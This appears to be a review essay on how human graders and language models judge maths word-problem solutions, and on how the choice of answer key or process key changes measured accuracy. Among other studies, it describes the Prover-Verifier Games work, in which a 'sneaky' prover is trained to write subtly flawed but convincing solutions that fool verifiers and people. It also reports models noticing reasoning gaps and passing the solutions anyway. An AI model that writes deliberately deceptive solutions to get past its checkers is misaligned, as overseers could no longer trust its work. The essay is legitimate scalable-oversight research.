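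Two-thirds of the solutions each participant graded deserved rejection. People who keep finding faults have a reason to go on looking, so they might read less carefully if only one solution in thirty were flawed. The calculations above assume that graders behave the same way whatever the proportion of flawed solutions, and this study can't test that assumption.

The problems were easy as well. GSM8K needs only school arithmetic, but participants still failed to solve about a fifth of the problems. Many of them would be unable to follow a solution to a competition problem, let alone notice a missing case. Trained mathematicians would do better, but they would face harder material with subtler flaws. The 74.5% measures ordinary adults on word problems, and there is no obvious way to convert it into an estimate for the experts who grade olympiad solutions.

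### Missed the fault or rejected the rule

The recorded grade of 3 doesn't show why a participant gave full marks to the solution about Henry's bike trip. She may have overlooked the missing subtraction, or she may have noticed it was missing, done 40 − 15 in her head, and decided that no reasonable teacher would deduct a mark for it.

The rubric allows the second reading. A 3 is reserved for work that answers all parts of the question "accurately and completely", which a reader could take to mean the answer and not the working. The rubric mentions logical leaps only in a list of significant errors that earn a 1. None of the six examples explains how to mark a missing step.

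One of the examples has a missing step that its explanation doesn't mention. The question asks how many pupils are catching up on homework but leaves out facts needed to answer it. The pupil's solution finds that 12 + 8 = 20 pupils are doing other things, then gives the answer 4 without showing the subtraction from 24. The solution scores 0, and the stated reason is that the pupil invented the premises, so a participant who studied this example would learn nothing from it about missing steps.

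*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses more explicit grading instructions. They list skipping intermediate steps as a flaw and tell a language model to fail a solution with an unsupported step, even if the final answer is correct. If Sun and colleagues' participants had read a rule like that, full marks for Henry's solution would be much stronger evidence of an oversight.

However, a participant who saw the gap and thought it minor could have given a 2, which would have counted as a rejection. She would have been marked wrong only if she decided the gap deserved no penalty and gave a 3. Some people surely did, since the missing line is one subtraction with both numbers in plain view, but it would be surprising if everyone who gave a 3 had noticed the gap.

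The models' written notes show that they sometimes notice a gap and excuse it. DeepSeek-R1 observed that Henry's solution never wrote out the subtraction, assumed that the student had done it "internally", and gave full marks. Four smaller or open models still did worse on VAIR than on the controls when the team told them that a solution with logical gaps must fail even if its answer is right.

Sun and colleagues also looked for signs that models detect flaws they don't penalise. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether a solution was sound. For OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B, the classifier correctly classified 84% of the shuffled solutions, while the model itself rejected only 23%. For solutions with missing steps, the gap was smaller, at 57% to 41%. The activations therefore often contained information about the flaw, but this doesn't prove that the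 model used that information and accepted the solution anyway.

This would be easier to find out with people. After the grading, an experimenter could show each participant the deleted line, much as Inglis and colleagues showed mathematicians an objection to the calculus proof. The experimenter could then ask whether they had noticed the line was missing and whether they wanted to change their mark. Participants who lowered their mark would probably have missed the fault. Those who kept it at 3 would be disagreeing with the annotation rule, so counting their verdicts as false acceptances would measure their opinion of the rule more than their ability to read a solution.

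## Measuring help for human graders when the answer serves as the key

Graders who miss many flawed solutions could be given help, such as clearer solutions, a better display or an AI model's comments. Experimenters can test this help by comparing the accuracy of graders with and without it. The choice of key affects the graders' measured accuracy, and it can also determine whether the help seems to work.

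### How useful help can look harmful

The same batch of 200 solutions contains 120 sound solutions, 50 wrong answers and 30 false-positive solutions (15% of the batch). Suppose a tool draws attention to weak steps, and its only effect is that graders reject 90% of the false-positive solutions instead of 50%.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions passed | 108 of 120 | 108 of 120 |
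| Wrong answers rejected | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False-positive solutions rejected | 15 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Accuracy under the process key | 163 of 200 (81.5%) | 175 of 200 (87.5%) |
| Accuracy under the answer key | 163 of 200 (81.5%) | 151 of 200 (75.5%) |

With the tool, graders' scores rise by six percentage points under the process key and fall by six under the answer key. Both changes come from the same 12 extra rejections, which are correct under the process key and mistakes under the answer key. An experimenter with only the answer key would conclude that the tool confuses people and would probably abandon it.

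A real tool usually has several effects at once, and its other effects can hide the reversal. If the tool also helped graders catch wrong answers, that gain would count under both keys. In this batch, though, the gain could not make up for the loss under the answer key, because catching all ten of the remaining wrong answers would add only five points.

The two keys give opposite directions for the change whenever the effect on false-positive solutions is larger than the combined effect on all other solutions. This is unlikely on easy problems, where false-positive solutions are rare.

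### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to help graders by changing the solutions themselves. They used GPT-4-era models and grade-school word problems. They call a solution legible if a reader can check it easily, and they hoped that solutions a weak model could check would also be easier for people to check.

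The method is a repeated contest between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind it. Each round has two stages.

1. The team trains the verifier to give higher scores to correct solutions than to incorrect ones.
2. The team trains the prover to write solutions that the verifier scores highly. Half the time its instructions tell it to be helpful, and it earns a reward for solutions that are convincing and correct. The other half, they tell it to be sneaky, and it earns a reward for solutions that are convincing and incorrect.

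The next round trains a new verifier on data that includes the previous provers' solutions, so its training covers the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers.

Throughout training, a solution counts as "correct" if an algebra program finds that its final answer matches the reference. In the sneaky role, the model is prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the solution, and is warned of negative feedback if the answer stays the same.

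This leaves out wrong steps that still lead to the right answer, as a change to one of the sneaky solutions shows. Tom and Jerry have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The sneaky prover calculates 1150/400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons, and concludes that each of them owes $100. The true quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. If the prover had written 2.25, the division would still have been wrong, but rounding up would have given three gallons and the right answer. The training would have penalised the sneaky prover for that solution and taught the verifier to accept it.

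The paper's theory uses the same definition. In it, a protocol is complete if the helpful prover always produces correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and sound if the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Under idealised assumptions, Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game has a certain equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can.

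A verifier can be "sound" in this sense and still accept flawed reasoning. It would satisfy both definitions perfectly if it ignored the steps, solved every problem itself and compared answers. Kirchner and colleagues assume that the verifier is too weak to do that, which is reasonable for a small model but less so for an adult grading school arithmetic.

### What happened to the human graders

The team then asked 75 paid graders to judge solutions from several stages of training. Graders had 45 seconds for each solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and had to guess if they ran out of time. Each grader saw a balanced mix of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The team dropped four graders who did no better than that, and collected 15,983 judgements in all.

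The researchers told graders to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but scored their verdicts by the final answer. The paper's sample task shows how the two standards could conflict. The problem is to find the weight of a container with five animals inside. The solution states that "the pink frog is a green toad", evidently meaning that they weigh the same, and reaches the correct total of 260 pounds. Graders were supposed to be lenient about language, so most would presumably pass it. A grader who took the line literally and failed the solution would be scored as wrong because the final answer is correct.

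The paper plots the changes in human accuracy without stating the percentages, but the directions are clear.

| Solutions graded | Human accuracy as training went on |
|---|---|
| From a prover trained only to get right answers | Fell, and graders took longer |
| From the helpful prover | Rose, and graders became faster |
| From the sneaky prover | Fell, in a pilot study with design problems |

By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the model before training, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. It solved fewer than the prover trained only for right answers, and the paper calls this gap in accuracy a legibility tax.

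The first row is harder to interpret. The prover trained only for right answers began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Suppose nobody could follow the text for 20% of its right answers, which would make up 10% of a balanced sample. A grader who failed them all would score ten points lower under the answer key than one who passed them all, even though she had followed the instruction to judge the whole solution.

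This scoring is defensible for a study of legibility. A right answer in a garbled solution is of little use to someone who has to check it, so a rejection suggests that the solution wasn't clear enough. But the fall in accuracy doesn't show that people became worse at judging reasoning. Separate error rates for right and wrong answers would have helped, because more false rejections would suggest unreadable text, and more false acceptances hidden errors.

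The gain for the helpful prover is more convincing because its solutions remained coherent and false-positive solutions are uncommon on problems this easy. At the 3.5% rate that *ProcessBench* found on GSM8K, such solutions would make up less than 2% of a balanced sample, so switching keys could hardly change the result.

The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker because it comes from ten graders who had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy declined even though practice should have improved it, which could mean that the flaws became subtler or that the graders got tired. A separate check supports the first explanation. When GPT-4 rated short passages of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, as one would expect if a solution had a single bad step and the steps around it became sounder.

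### Changing the display instead of the solution

Another way to help graders is to present the same reasoning better. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary text with three interactive displays. One split the text into steps that the reader could go through with buttons, another set the steps out like a computer program, and the third drew them as a graph, with quantities as nodes and operations as the lines between them. All three put the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour.

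The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and dropped four whose average time per question was implausibly short or long. The remaining 125 each used one format to judge ten solutions to GSM8K problems, with no time limit. If they thought a solution was wrong, they also had to identify the faulty step.

The errors came from an existing dataset that sorts planted errors into nine types, including miscalculations, wrong units, missing steps and values that contradict the problem. Every participant saw one solution with each type of error and one correct solution. The ground truth was therefore the planted error, which is much closer to a process key than to an answer key.

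| Format | Right verdict on the solution | Right step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format did significantly better than ordinary text on the first two measures, in the statistical sense. The three interactive formats didn't differ significantly from one another, and the times didn't differ significantly either. The statistics call for some caution because the paper prints the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, steps and times. Three different measures would hardly ever produce identical values, so at least two are probably copying errors.

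The bigger weakness is that nine out of ten solutions were flawed, so someone who rejected everything without reading would score 90%, higher than the average for any format. A display could therefore raise scores just by making people more suspicious. Participants rejecting solutions at random would match the score for ordinary text if they rejected 79% of them, and the score for the graph if they rejected 94.5%.

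The step results rule out anything that crude. The solutions had between four and seven steps, so someone guessing blindly would pick the faulty step at most a quarter of the time. The improvement was also larger for steps than for verdicts (19 points against 12 with the graph), which suggests that people were finding more of the faults.

The verdict scores also limit what share of the flawed solutions people could have caught. With ordinary text, participants rejected between 70.6% of flawed solutions (if they passed every correct one) and 81.7% (if they passed no correct ones). With the graph, the range is 84.0% to 95.1%. The ranges don't overlap, so participants who used the graph caught a larger share of the flawed solutions.

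However, the scores are consistent with any rate of false rejection. Each format had about 31 participants, who judged one correct solution each, and the paper doesn't report those verdicts separately. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced design with all nine types of error would have needed 18 solutions per person, which they thought too tiring. They could have given each participant five correct solutions and five with different types of error, and varied the types between participants.

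The study also doesn't separate errors that changed the final answer from any that left it intact. In one of its problems, a bathroom is ten 6-inch tiles wide and 20 long, so it measures 5 feet by 10 feet and has an area of 50 square feet. A solution that gave the width as 10 feet and the length as 5 would contain two false statements and still reach 50. The colours and the summary might make that swap easy to notice. But if nearly all the planted errors led to wrong answers, the results mainly show that better displays help people trace a wrong answer to its source. In that case, the effect on false-positive solutions could be quite different.

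### Errors serious enough to change the conclusion

Some researchers leave out most false-positive solutions on purpose. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of sound and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. The researchers built the datasets to test methods of helping people supervise AI models, and they concentrated on errors serious enough to produce a wrong conclusion.

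The mathematical part starts from TheoremQA, a collection of university-level questions that also covers physics, engineering, computing and finance. The team split experts' solutions into numbered steps and had GPT-4 insert an error in each, then reviewed and revised the results by hand. Of 187 solutions, 95 remained after this process. Four of these corrupted solutions still gave the right answer despite a significant calculation error.

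Four flawed solutions and the 95 sound originals reach the right answer, so the set's false-positive rate is 4/99, or about 4%. An answer key would mislabel only those four of the 190 solutions. Four cases are far too few to measure how well anyone detects such solutions, because a single verdict would change the detection rate by 25 percentage points.

This design settles most arguments about severity. Experts can disagree about whether a gap matters, but anyone competent can work through a solution and see whether an error changes the answer. For another of the datasets, built on very hard science questions, the team asked experts to write flawed solutions with a wrong answer and one unambiguous first error, so a grader who passes one has made a mistake by almost any standard.

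The drawback is that a grader who can solve the problem can reject nearly every flawed solution by checking the final answer, without reading any of the steps. A high score may therefore reflect skill at solving problems more than skill at judging reasoning.

An error's effect on the answer is also a poor guide to how serious it is. Version D of the 2¹⁰⁰ problem relies on a false rule but gets the right answer, so its error would not count as serious by this test.

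To make up for this, the team added a second task, identifying the actual error. Judging a solution and explaining what is wrong with it turned out to be partly separate skills. GPT-4o was about as good as stronger models at telling sound solutions to the science questions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error.

For the programming dataset, programmers checked arguments about whether a program works. They found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict, or about half. That isn't a natural rate, because the team obtained many of the arguments by telling a model which verdict to defend. The team left the 323 flawed arguments out of the main analysis and turned most of them into a separate test.

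The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, gives results for newer models. A language model decided whether each description of a fault matched the reference description.

| Arguments about programs | Experts who named the reference fault | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | 59.6% | 76.8% |
| Right verdict, faulty reasoning | 26.4% | 40.1% |

After reading some of the failures, the researchers suggest that flaws are easier to find in an argument with a wrong conclusion. That fits the results on VAIR, where people and especially models did worse when the answer was right. But the low scores could also mean, as the researchers acknowledge, that experts disagree about what is wrong with these arguments. If the conclusion is wrong, there is at least one fault that everybody has to look for. An argument with a right conclusion may have several small faults,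 and two careful readers might choose different ones.

### When the help comes from the model under review

Graders can also get help from an AI model's own arguments. Two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) are relevant, although neither used maths solutions. Participants chose between two answers to questions about American law, surgery and Lojban, so an answer key was appropriate.

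In the first experiment in the later version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people discussed questions with a model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. Neither group was more accurate than the model alone. The researchers found no overall advantage from showing both arguments, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

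Those two findings are compatible because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. A gain of 12 points on those would raise overall accuracy by three points, and a loss of four points on the other questions would cancel it. The average can therefore stay the same even when accuracy improves on the questions the model got wrong, which is the improvement that matters most to someone checking an AI model's work.

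In the main experiment, 106 people saw the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research suggestions from the model. The suggestions didn't help, as accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several explained they found nothing to contradict it.

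These were lay people working on specialist questions, and a mathematician who can check a step herself may be less inclined to defer. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about showing graders an AI assessment before they have formed a view, which Kong and colleagues did when they built their key. A simple precaution is to record the grader's verdict before and after they see the assessment. The experimenter can then count how often the assessment corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one.

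### What to report

Researchers should report accuracy under both keys so that studies of this kind can be compared. They should also give separate results for sound solutions, wrong answers and false-positive solutions, and say how often graders who rejected a solution had found the real fault.

Even two overall scores can mislead. Suppose a tool tells graders only whether the final answer is right, and they follow it without reading the steps. On the batch of 200, they would score 100% under the answer key and 85% under the process key, the same as the earlier grader who only compared answers, and up from 81.5% under both. The tool would look helpful under either key, and only the separate results would show that the graders had gone from catching half of the false-positive solutions to catching none.

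Separate results also let readers apply a finding to a different mix of problems. The next table shows the effect of a tool that raises the rejection rate for false-positive solutions from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else. It assumes that half of the solutions have right answers and uses the false-positive rates from *ProcessBench*.

| Source of problems | False-positive solutions in the batch | Change under the process key | Change under the answer key |
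|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.75% | +0.7 points | −0.7 points |
| MATH | 9.4% | +3.8 points | −3.8 points |
| OlympiadBench | 16.1% | +6.4 points | −6.4 points |
| Omni-MATH | 25.9% | +10.4 points | −10.4 points |

Two teams could test this tool, measure the same effect on graders, and publish gains of 0.7 and 10.4 points. If they also reported the separate rates, readers could see that their results agreed.

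Both versions of *FindTheFlaws* point out that most studies of help for graders haven't checked whether people who reject a flawed solution have found what is wrong with it. This check can change the result considerably. Suppose graders named the real fault in 14 of the 15 false-positive solutions they rejected without the first tool, but in only 18 of the 27 they rejected with it, because the tool also prompted unfounded objections. Rejections would have risen by 12, but the number of faults found by only four.

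Asking for a step number, as Zhou and colleagues did, makes this easy to score. It works less well for a missing case or an unjustified assumption, because graders may reasonably point to different lines. It is therefore worth collecting a short written reason too, which someone then has to compare with the key. If a grader names a real fault that the key doesn't list, the experimenter should correct the key and rescore everyone, so that graders don't lose marks for correct answers.
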